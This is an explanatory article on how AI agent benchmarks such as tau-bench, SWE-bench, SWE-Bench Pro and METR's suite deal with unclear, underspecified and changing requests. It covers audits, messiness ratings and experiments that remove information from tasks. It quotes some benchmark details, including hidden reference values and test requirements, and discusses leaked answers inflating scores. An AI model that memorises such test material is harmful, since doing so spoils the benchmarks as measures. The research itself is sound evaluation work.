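# How AI benchmarks handle ambiguous, ill-defined and changing tasks

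## What makes a task unclear, and how a benchmark scores one

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems or to track one system over time. Early benchmarks for language models consisted mostly of questions with known answers. Many newer ones test agents, which are language models that work through many steps with tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line. An agent might have to repair a program, change an airline booking or fill in a spreadsheet, and a checking program then determines whether the task is done.

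Most benchmark tasks give the agent everything it needs in the request, and the request stays the same until the work is marked. People at work rarely write requests like that. They leave out a date, use a word that has two meanings in their company, ask for two things that exclude each other, change their minds halfway, or ask for the wrong thing. How much anyone can learn about such work from a benchmark score depends on how the benchmark's designers handled unclear requests, which in turn depends heavily on how they mark.

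### The parts of a benchmark

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service test. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop's rules allow only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts.

- The **request** is what she types to the agent.
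- The **environment** is a shop database with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, fifteen tools for reading and changing it, and a policy document.
- The **hidden reference** is the intended result, which the agent never sees. Here it consists of one change to the database (the bottle goes back) and two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64, that must appear in the agent's messages.
- The **grader** is a short program that compares the final database with the reference, searches the messages for the two amounts, and gives 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

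Later benchmarks keep this pattern. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) defines each of its 507 business tasks by a starting state, a goal, a set of tools, a simulated user and a list of hidden checks. It multiplies the check results, so a single failure fails the task. Some checks look for harmful side effects, such as a change to the wrong customer's record.

Mei Davis is a simulated user, a program that plays the person who set the task. Simulated users are usually language models with hidden information; *τ-bench* used an early version of GPT-4 working from a script. When ordinary code can't compare the results, designers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. LLM judges can grade free text but make odd mistakes. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, recalls one that faulted a task's instructions because a test assumed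 that a person was shorter than three metres.

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tool calls and decides when it stops. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the model and the harness together. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses on deliberately unclear tasks. Moving from a harness called OpenClaw to one called NullClaw raised the average success of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by 8.6 percentage points and lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1. Computing resources also affect scores. In separate experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, Anthropic measured a gap of 6 points between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources.

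### Why automatic grading favours one checkable result

The *τ-bench* grader works only if each task has exactly one correct ending, and Yao and colleagues had to ensure this by hand. If the customer's script does not name a preferred payment method, for example, the simulated customer may name different ones in different runs, and two equally good conversations will leave different databases. So they wrote a script, ran an agent on it, read the record, repaired the script and repeated this until they were certain that no ambiguity was left. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and re-examined every one with little or no success. They say that writing tasks this way is slow and takes care, but makes grading fast and objective. Even with an unambiguous script, the agent still has to draw details out of the customer.

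Bercovich's rules, which grew out of work on Terminal-Bench, make the same trade-off explicit. A task description should leave nothing to guesswork. Two experts who read it should be able to write separate graders that accept the same work. Designers should reject tasks with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". If an instruction permits several reasonable approaches, the designer must either write a grader that accepts all of them or tighten the instruction. Bercovich usually recommends tightening the instruction, because writing the grader is the hard part.

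That last piece of advice probably explains more than any principle does, because each additional acceptable answer makes the grader harder to write and easier to get wrong, while adding a sentence to the request takes almost no effort. Other guides give similar advice. Anthropic asks for tasks on which two experts would independently give the same verdict, and *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on the design of agent tests, counts a task as valid only if a program can check success and the stored final state is correct.

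A capable system can fail an unclear task because the designer left something out, as when a task asks for a script without naming a file path but the tests look in one particular place. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous instructions, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. After these faults were fixed and the model was run with a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes faults in a task's set-up from faults in the grading of its outcome, and CORE-Bench had both kinds.

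Bercovich also objects to task authors who start from a working prompt and delete words until models fail, arguing that withholding a fact makes a task unfair without making it hard. The objection is strong if the agent has no way to recover the fact, but weaker if the agent can ask a user or if the designer wants to know whether the agent notices the gap.

Favoring tidy tasks limits what benchmarks cover. Li and colleagues concede that benchmark design "naturally favors tasks whose outcomes are easy to specify and execute", and the survey *Work Agents* (2026) notes that tests built around software environments can cover only work whose end states a program can verify.

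### Well-structured problems and wicked ones

Researchers were arguing about this boundary half a century before anyone tested agents. Herbert Simon was one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, gathered six characteristics of a well-structured problem:

1. A definite criterion exists for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical process can apply it.
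2. At least one "problem space", a formal way of writing down situations, can represent the starting state, the goal and every state the solver may reach or consider on the way.
3. A problem space can also represent the moves, both the legal ones and any others the solver might consider.
4. One or more such spaces can represent any knowledge the solver can acquire about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation predicts the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
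6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Simon declined to turn the list into a formal definition and treated structure as a matter of degree. Designing a house is near the ill-structured end. The architect starts with no definite test of a good design, the possible materials run from field stone to camel hides, and no scale model predicts whether the roof will leak. Even chess, the usual example of a well-structured problem, is not fully well structured. A best move exists in principle, but no practical computation finds it, so a chess program maximises some approximation instead. Simon concluded that most problems in the world are ill structured and become well structured only as someone prepares them for a solver.

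This fairly describes what Yao and colleagues did when they polished their scripts. The designers structure the task before the test begins, and the score covers the remaining work. Simon agreed that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring the problem, but he rejected the claim that no real problem solving is left after that, so he would not have dismissed the score. He also expected existing methods to extend to ill-structured work. In his example, an architect works on one small, well-structured piece at a time, such as the heating, while memory, the client and the site keep changing the larger problem.

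Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, drew a harder line in the same year. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, contrasted "tame" problems, such as an equation or a checkmate in five moves, with "wicked" ones, such as where to put a freeway or how to change a school curriculum. They gave wicked problems ten properties:

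1. They have no definitive formulation, because the information needed to understand the problem depends on the solution one has in mind.
2. They have no stopping rule. The planner stops when time, money or patience runs out.
3. Solutions are good or bad, and never true or false.
4. No immediate or final test of a solution exists, since its consequences keep arriving.
5. Every attempt counts, because nobody can build a freeway just to see how it works.
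6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions or all the permitted moves.
7. Each problem is essentially unique.
8. Each problem may be a symptom of another.
9. Several explanations fit the facts, and the choice among them settles what kind of solution follows.
10. The planner has no right to be wrong, and answers for the consequences.

The first four cause the most problems for a benchmark. The first means that the request is never complete, the second that the work has no natural end, the third that there is no correct answer, and the fourth that no test could confirm one. The fifth also conflicts with ordinary practice, since a benchmark resets its environment after each try.

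Simon saw a continuum here, whereas Rittel and Webber thought that planning problems differ inherently from those of science. Simon's view is more useful for testing AI systems. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and environmental problems, argues that researchers need to know how wicked a problem is and in which respects. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) likewise places problem types along a range, with troubleshooting in the middle and design among the ill-structured ones. Ordinary office work is often mixed, because a report can contain both sums that a program can check and a recommendation that it cannot. Zhou and Shbita (2026) write in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* that many current evaluations already target tasks with unclear inputs and outputs and ambiguous criteria of success.

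### Five conditions, and one sales report

An invented example helps distinguish the different kinds of unclear request. A manager at a furniture company writes to an agent: "Report our net sales for April to June 2026, by region, with returned goods subtracted. Use the finance ledger. One page, for the board." The company invoiced €4.6 million in those months and took back goods worth €0.4 million. The hidden reference is therefore €4.2 million, with €1.9 million in the North, €1.4 million in the South and €0.9 million in the West. This fully specified request is the full-information condition, the baseline against which experimenters measure the other conditions.

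A task can be unclear because of **missing information**, as when the manager leaves out the dates. The ledger runs to the end of September, but the board postponed its spring review and still wants April to June. If the agent uses the latest quarter without saying so, it has made a silent assumption. Asking the manager which quarter to use is a clarification request.

**Ambiguity.** The manager's request includes the dates again but now says only "our sales", with no mention of returns. Some people in the company use "sales" for the €4.6 million and others for the €4.2 million. Huang and colleagues define an ambiguous request as one that supports several reasonable interpretations, and a request with missing information as one that omits a key requirement. They call both kinds underspecified. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction but uses "underspecification"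 only for missing information, so comparing the two groups' figures requires some care. The distinction is thin in any case, since one could also say the request is missing the word "net".

**Conflicting requirements.** The manager wants returns subtracted and the total to match the July press release, which gave €4.6 million. An honest report can't do both. Rittel and Webber mention this case under their sixth property, where they say that a problem description may require A and not-A at once.

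**Goal revision.** The agent has finished the regional table when the manager writes again to say the board now wants the figures by product line. The agent can still use some of its work (the right months, the subtraction of returns), but not all of it. Changing a goal differs from revealing its details bit by bit. Li and colleagues' simulated users reveal facts when the agent asks for them, but their objective stays fixed, so the benchmark contains no goal revisions.

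**Wrong task framing.** Task framing is the choice of which problem to solve and what counts as solving it. Sales rose in all three regions, but profits fell because freight costs went up. The board wants the report because it saw profits fall and suspects a weak region. A flawless table of regional sales would meet the request without explaining why profits fell.

| Version of the request | Does a hidden reference exist? |
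|---|---|
| Full information | Yes: €4.2 million, split by region |
| Missing information (no dates) | Yes, the same one; the manager knows the dates |
| Ambiguity ("our sales") | Yes, the same one, if the manager has one meaning in mind |
| Conflicting requirements | Only if the manager has a priority to reveal, or the designer counts pointing out the conflict as the right result; otherwise none |
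| Goal revision | Yes, but the second replaces the first |
| Wrong task framing | Yes for the request as written, which is the wrong target; for the board's real problem, only if the designer planted a cause such as freight |
| Ill-defined ("give the board a useful picture of sales") | None |

The last row differs from the others because the manager has not decided what "useful" means. The agent cannot find out by asking, and anyone writing a hidden reference would have to invent an answer. The same problem can arise under any of the five conditions. For example, a manager who has never thought about returns has no intended meaning of "sales" for the agent to discover.

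Huang and colleagues' benchmark contains a real task much like the invented one. The agent must combine a sales policy with transaction records, leave out returns, and submit totals for three regions that add up to 2,200. The full version names the authoritative source and shows the form of the answer. In the ambiguous version, the agent must determine which of the available sources is appropriate. The version with missing information omits the guidance about sources and the instructions for submitting. The reference is the same for every version, so an agent can submit a report that fits the wording of the request and still fail, because the grader compares the report with what the requester meant.

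### One success or every time: pass@k and pass^k

Agents can behave differently from run to run, so designers run each task several times. Two measures are common. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k tries. Pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the share that it solves in all k tries.

Pass@3 and pass^3 can differ by as much as 100 percentage points. A system that succeeds exactly once in three tries on every task has an average success rate of 33%, a pass@3 of 100% and a pass^3 of 0%. Another system that succeeds on all three tries for a third of the tasks, and never on the others, scores 33% on all three measures. The average alone doesn't show whether a system succeeds occasionally on every task or dependably on a third of them.

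When designers have more runs than k, they estimate both figures by counting. If a task has n runs and c successes, and C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. For a single task with a constant chance of success the arithmetic is simpler: Anthropic's guide gives the example of a 75% chance per try, which makes three successes in a row about 42% likely.

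That shortcut fails for a whole benchmark because some tasks are much easier than others. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single tries, and it solved 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 tries (its pass^20). If it had had a 66.5% chance on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so it must almost never fail a large group of the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time.

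Unclear requests widen this gap for reasons that have little to do with skill. Suppose an agent reads "our sales" as invoiced sales half the time and as net sales the other half, and calculates the total correctly each time. Over three tries, its expected pass@3 is 87.5% and its expected pass^3 is 12.5%. The manager, who sends the request once, has an even chance of giving the board the wrong total.

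## What inspection of existing benchmarks shows they leave out

A reader can tell which of the five conditions a benchmark contains by reading its tasks, without running a model. Auditors have done this most thoroughly for the SWE-bench family of software repair tests and the suite from METR, a non-profit that studies how capable AI agents are.

SWE-bench (2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A user reports a fault or asks for a feature in a short text called an issue, and the project's maintainers later accept a change that resolves it. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the change. The grader runs the tests that came with the accepted change, and the agent never sees those tests. SWE-bench Verified (2024) is a hand-screened set of 500 of these tasks. SWE-Bench Pro covers longer changes and adds written requirements to each issue. Its public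 part has 731 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired that public set and cut it to 642 tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from one second to 30 hours.

In the table below, "accidental" means that the benchmark unintentionally included unclear tasks and the grader treated them like any others. "Planted" means that the designers included the condition on purpose. "Not examined" means that neither designers nor auditors looked for it.

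| Suite | Missing information | Ambiguity | Conflicting requirements | Goal revision | Wrong task framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Accidental, common | Accidental, common | Not examined | Absent | Accidental, at least once |
| SWE-bench Verified | Screened out, some left | Screened out, some left | Not examined | Absent | Not examined |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Accidental, about a fifth of tasks | Accidental | Accidental, about 2% of tasks | Absent | Not examined |
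| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Repaired or removed | Repaired or removed | Repaired or removed | Absent | Not examined |
| METR's suite | Designed out | Designed out | Not examined | Absent | One "messiness" factor comes close |
| τ-bench | Planted; the customer knows the details | Removed by hand | Planted in at least one task, with a scripted preference | Not a separate condition | Not a separate condition |

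Most of the activity is in the first two columns. Goal revision is absent from the SWE-bench family because the agent receives one text and works alone until it finishes. It is also absent from METR's suite. One of the paper's main authors confirms in a later note for METR that no task involves a conversation with a person over several turns. In SWE-Bench Pro, the conflicts are between the request and the hidden tests, so even an agent that reads the request carefully cannot notice them.

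τ-bench is the only suite in the table in which the agent can ask somebody a question. That difference explains much of how the designers of the other suites have treated unclear tasks.

### How unclear tasks get filtered out

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) is the best record of such a screening. The company wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models work on their own, but it had found tasks that looked impossible. It and the SWE-bench team had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately scored each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. A score of 2 or 3 on either measure from any developer was enough to remove the task.

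The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified and 61.1% as having unfair tests. After also counting other major faults, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and built the 500-task set from the rest.

Many tasks must have had both faults. The shares of tasks that were underspecified (38.3%) and that had tests that could reject a valid answer (61.1%) add up to 99.4%, but OpenAI removed only 68.3% of the tasks, so at least 31.1% had both. That is at least four in five of the underspecified tasks. Some of this overlap probably comes from how developers marked the tasks, because a developer who sees two reasonable readings of an issue will also see that the tests accept only one of them.

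One of OpenAI's examples comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and ended the report with "Is there anything I am missing?" An agent first has to decide whether this is a fault. The hidden test passes only if the function warns that the setting is unused and will be removed, in a fixed wording that names versions 0.22 and 0.24, so an agent that made the obvious repair and got the setting to work would fail. The maintainers agreed on that wording in a discussion that the agent can't read.

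With the best open-source harness, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the screened version, Verified. Part of the rise is because Verified contains fewer long tasks. However, OpenAI also found higher scores within individual difficulty bands, most clearly among the easier tasks, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks from every band.

OpenAI admits that the filter was probably too strict, since one severe mark out of three was enough to exclude a request. But these were real requests, and maintainers resolved all of them. If the share that left out something important is anywhere near 38.3%, then unclear requests are a normal part of this work, and the maintainers had ways of dealing with them that the benchmark does not give the agent.

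Later researchers have continued to filter benchmark tasks. To get a clean test set, *One to More, More to One* (2026) dropped 113 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks, 109 of them because public audits had found the specification incomplete or the required result not fully determined. Screening by hand costs roughly $100 a task, so others want to automate it. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) introduces ExLabel, which uses a language model to learn from past human annotations and label new tasks. It counts a task as underspecified if some necessary fact appears only in the reference solution or the tests.

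ExLabel can also clean training data. The researchers used it to filter 5,000 tasks, then trained a small model on successful attempts at the remaining ones. That model solved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified, beating a model trained on the unfiltered tasks by 21.7%. This is a real gain on well-specified work, but Verified has already had most of its unclear tasks removed, so a score on it can hardly be used to tell whether the same training made the model worse at noticing gaps in a task's instructions.

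### What became of SWE-bench Verified

AI companies used SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of coding ability for about a year and a half. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9% and rising slowly, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and the reviews found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

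In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required an implementation detail that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, the tests for one task import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the request, so a working fix with any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour outside the request. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but the maintainers had fixed three in the same change, and the tests check all three.

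The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, but that is still about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated for Verified. Epoch based its estimate mainly on maintainers having accepted every fix and three annotators having vetted every task, but the annotators seem to have missed many flaws.

The answers had also leaked into training data. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the accepted fix or the exact wording of the request for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests need a parameter named `edit_only` that the request does not ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Leaks especially distort results on underspecified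 tasks, because a model that has memorized the hidden reference can supply the missing details, while a model that reasons well from the request alone fails.

Verified's tests were also too lenient in places. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened them and retested 11,041 previously passing solutions from the 30 leading agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184, or about a fifth. Screening for clear requests evidently did not ensure that the tests would catch wrong solutions.

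OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. Its automated review had found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, its human reviewers had found 249, and the company estimated the true share at about 30%. The reviewing agents had access to each project's code, which helped them distinguish ambiguities that a careful reader could resolve using nearby code and local conventions from gaps that reading the code could not fill. Earlier annotators could easily confuse the two.

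### Testing the designers' reason

Designers say they remove vague requests mainly because hidden tests can fail solutions based on a sensible reading of them. The repair of SWE-Bench Pro comes close to an experiment on this claim, because Dan and colleagues rewrote requests but refused to edit hidden tests to fit them. If the designers are right, agents should start passing once the requests state what the tests check.

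Dan and colleagues sorted each faulty task by its main defect. In 141 tasks the tests required something missing from the request, and in 15 the request contradicted the tests. They repaired 129 of these 156 and discarded the rest, for instance where a fuller request would have given the solution away. Most repairs for missing requirements were short additions to the request, such as an exact value, an ordering or a piece of text. An edit that came out of the engineers' review could go into the release only after a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a working solution from the new request.

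One repaired task, from the security scanner Vuls, involves listing the applications installed on a Mac. Under the original instructions, the agent was to use the folder's name when an application's name was unreadable. Two agents did that and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample" because the maintainers' code happened to remove ".app". The new instructions include removing it.

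Dan and colleagues followed up 27 repaired requests. For 18 of them, every system tried on the original version had failed. After the repair, all the frontier systems solved 15. Only some of the systems were the same before and after, so better models may account for some of the improvement. But Claude Opus 5 was tested both times, and it is hard to see what besides the repair could explain the success on the Vuls task. The designers' reason holds up fairly well. At least one system had passed each of the other nine requests before the repair, whether by inference, luck or memory.

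The result justifies removing vague tasks from SWE-bench, where the agent has nobody to ask, but it doesn't justify the usual practice of leaving them out of agent testing altogether. A programmer who received the Vuls request at work could have clarified it with one question.

This omission matters more now that the clear tasks have become easy. On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of tasks, and at least one frontier system solves every task. A test of only complete requests can now barely separate the strongest agents.

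### METR's sixteen messiness factors

METR rated its tasks without changing them. Its 2025 paper mainly reported a "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. This was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, the best model then tested, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues worried that real work contains awkward details that their tasks lacked, and that progress on such work might be slower.

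They therefore listed 16 properties that they thought were typical of real work and likely to make a task harder for an agent. Two contractors and one researcher labelled each of the suite's longer tasks (everything except 66 single-step questions) with the properties it had. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has.

| Factor | A task scores a point if … |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | it represents or comes from a real piece of work that nobody has deliberately simplified |
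| Resource limited | success depends on spending a one-time resource wisely, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| Not easily resettable | the agent can't easily get back to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistake available | a weaker worker in the field has more than a 20% chance of doing permanent damage to the score in the first half of the work |
| Dynamic environment | the surroundings change in ways that matter even if the agent does nothing |
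| Difficult counterfactuals | the agent struggles to tell whether its own actions caused an effect |
| Not purely automatic scoring | a program can't do all of the scoring |
| Implicit generalizability required | work could meet the stated conditions and still be useless for its evident purpose, and the scoring takes this into account |
| Non-explicit scoring description | hidden facts about the scoring leave the agent unsure of the best course |
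| Suboptimal behaviour exploited | an opponent or hostile program takes advantage of the agent's weaknesses |
| No provided verification mechanism | the agent has to do real work to check its answer |
| Real-time coordination | the agent must coordinate with others, or run several live processes at once |
| Self-modification required | the agent must change part of itself or build itself a new tool |
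| Self-improvement required | the agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
| Information seeking required | the agent must find out things it could not have known beforehand |
| Novel situation | an unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty |

Few of these factors concern the request itself. A non-explicit scoring description is a form of missing information, and the factor about implicit generalizability is close to wrong task framing. For example, a request for a small, accurate model leaves out speed, but a model that takes a minute to produce each word is useless. The dynamic environment factor covers changes in the world, not changes in the requester's goal. No factor covers a request that has two meanings or contradicts itself. The scores therefore relate only indirectly to unclear requests.

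The tasks scored low for messiness, averaging 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1% lower, and messiness explained roughly a quarter of the variation that length did not. But agents improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. On tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025, and the messier half showed no sign of a plateau.

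Kwa and colleagues note that they chose their messiness factors partly because they expected current models to struggle with them. The penalty for messiness may therefore be exaggerated, and it may not carry over to much older or newer models.

No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of METR's tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result because those tasks are more realistic. He has a point, since the actual headline result describes tidy work. But the 30% figure partly reflects task length, because METR's messier tasks also tend to be longer and agents fail more often on long tasks of any kind. The 8.1% figure is the better guide to the effect of messiness because it accounts for length.

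A different weakness seems more serious to me than either side's choice of headline.

Even the tasks in the "messier" half scored no more than 8 out of 16 for messiness, so the finding of equal progress only compares tidy tasks with somewhat less tidy ones. It can't rule out slower progress on work as messy as writing a research paper.

The success rates are now out of date. By late 2025 METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, and since May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that the suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The kind of task has changed less. METR still describes the tasks as self-contained, well-specified and much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour.

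David Rein, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, told Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that he expected METR to keep using time horizons, perhaps with factors of this kind weighted differently. He also thought that people's ability to specify tasks clearly might limit how much AI speeds up research.

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's longer tasks tested a wider set of task properties. GPT-5.4 explored each task's environment and rated the task on about 25 factors, most of them yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent could easily check its score or undo its mistakes. The analyst then compared these ratings with how much better or worse four newer models did than task length predicted. Only one factor, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, reached significance in the expected direction, and it did so barely and on one of three measures. The analyst attributed the weak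 results mainly to the method and the narrow range of tasks. None of the factors recorded whether the request was vague or incomplete, so the reanalysis doesn't show whether unclear requests affect performance.

### Where reading the tasks misleads

Agents do not necessarily fail under the conditions that benchmarks omit. METR deliberately made one of its tasks messier. In the original, the agent has to answer a question about "the AR report", which it must find among folders of documents. For the messier version, Kwa and colleagues replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and no longer said which report held the answer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the score of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%.

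In the transcripts, when o1 was given the name, it often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document used the name "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly and found the right document more often. This may explain the result, which would have been hard to predict from reading the two versions, though it comes from only one task and one old model.

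Inspecting a task can also fail to show how hard it is. METR gave three models a handful of real issues from its own code, without selecting for issues that a program could grade. The easiest for METR's staff was to write simple comments across ten files, which took them less than five minutes. An outside contractor needed more than an hour and a half, and the models failed in all of about 30 attempts. The task was hard because the request, though it looked trivial, left out knowledge of the project that the staff already had. An auditor with the same knowledge could easily have judged the request fully specified.

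## Experiments that remove information from a well-specified task

Researchers can remove a fact from a task to measure how much it matters, which is hard to judge by reading the task. They usually start with a task that has a complete request and a working grader, delete part of the request or make it vaguer, and run the same agent on both versions. The files, tools and grader stay the same, so any consistent difference in scores comes from the change to the request.

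In the furniture company example, an experimenter would delete the dates and still expect the answer €4.2 million. If an agent got the full version right nine times out of ten and the shortened version three times out of ten, removing the dates lowered its success rate by 60 percentage points. Dan and colleagues made a rough version of this comparison in reverse when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro, adding facts instead of removing them.

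This design avoids the problem that led designers to discard vague tasks, because the right answer comes from the full version and an ordinary program can still grade the work. But the agent is graded on details it may have had no way of knowing. Whether that is reasonable depends a good deal on what the experimenters removed.

### What a missing detail costs, and what an answer restores

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AMBIG-SWE*, applied the design to the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o rewrite each issue as a short summary, with instructions to leave out so much that a coding agent could not solve the problem from the summary alone. They then compared three settings:

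- **Full:** the agent gets the original issue and the developers' discussion of it.
- **Hidden:** the agent gets only the summary and has nobody to ask.
- **Interaction:** the agent gets the summary and can question a simulated user, who has the issue, the discussion and the names of the files that need changing.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues split the handling of missing information into three steps: noticing the gap, asking about it, and using the answer. Their best-known result is that interaction improved performance by "up to 74%" over the Hidden setting. This is a relative gain, so a 74% improvement would take an agent from solving 20% of the tasks to solving 34.8%. Even with interaction, all six models did significantly worse than in the Full setting. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full score, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

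The prompt in this experiment also told the agents that the user was holding back details and required them to ask. The 74% therefore measures how well agents can ask questions and use the answers, not whether they notice that details are missing.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran a separate test of whether agents seek missing information. Each agent received either the full issue or the summary, chosen at random, and could ask questions. Under a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 44% of the summaries. When told that its success depended on having all the details, it asked none for 18% of the summaries and asked needlessly for 3% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instruction. These models are all old now, and later tests such as *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) focus on whether agents ask at the right times.

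Getting an answer and using it turned out to be separate skills. When the prompt forced Qwen 3 Coder to ask questions, it put about six to the user per task, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4, but got only slightly more information. Claude looked through the code first and asked about what it couldn't find there. Qwen sometimes asked which file to change, got the answer, and then searched for the file anyway.

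The Hidden setting is based on SWE-bench Verified, whose solutions have leaked into training data. Vijayvargiya and colleagues mention that these leaks may have raised some Hidden scores, which would understate how much missing information hurts performance.

A summary that strips out nearly everything also can't show which omissions matter. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues removed only one or two facts at a time, and sorted them into four kinds:

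- **Goal:** what to produce, such as a file name or the columns of a table.
- **Constraint:** how to do it, such as a threshold, a date range or a rounding rule.
- **Input:** which file, database or version to use.
- **Context:** background knowledge, such as company jargon or the rule for overtime pay.

In one payroll task, the original request tells the agent to use an attendance file and a list of salary rates "to calculate the total earnings for each employee". The shortened request names the same two files and the same output columns but omits that phrase.

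A language model picks out the removable facts and rates each one for how much a wrong guess would hurt and how easily an agent could guess correctly. Pu and colleagues also run agents several times on each shortened request and classify the gap by the results. A gap is "outcome-critical" if every run fails, "divergent" if some runs succeed and the runs end in different states, and "benign" if all the runs succeed.

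They discard a fourth class, which they call "new task". For example, deleting the ages from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users. Agents will sensibly answer that request, and the old grader will mark them wrong. Any experiment that changes the request but keeps the grader needs to check for such cases.

The finished set has 285 variants: 100 from MCP-Atlas (a test of tool use), 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, and 85 from TheAgentCompany (a simulated software firm). The table shows pass@3, the share of tasks solved at least once in three tries, for the three models that are easiest to compare across the suites.

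| Suite | Model | Full request | Facts removed | Facts removed, user available | Runs in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 29% | 35% | 79% |
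| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did best on MCP-Atlas, where it fell from 100% to 47% and recovered to 78% with a user available.

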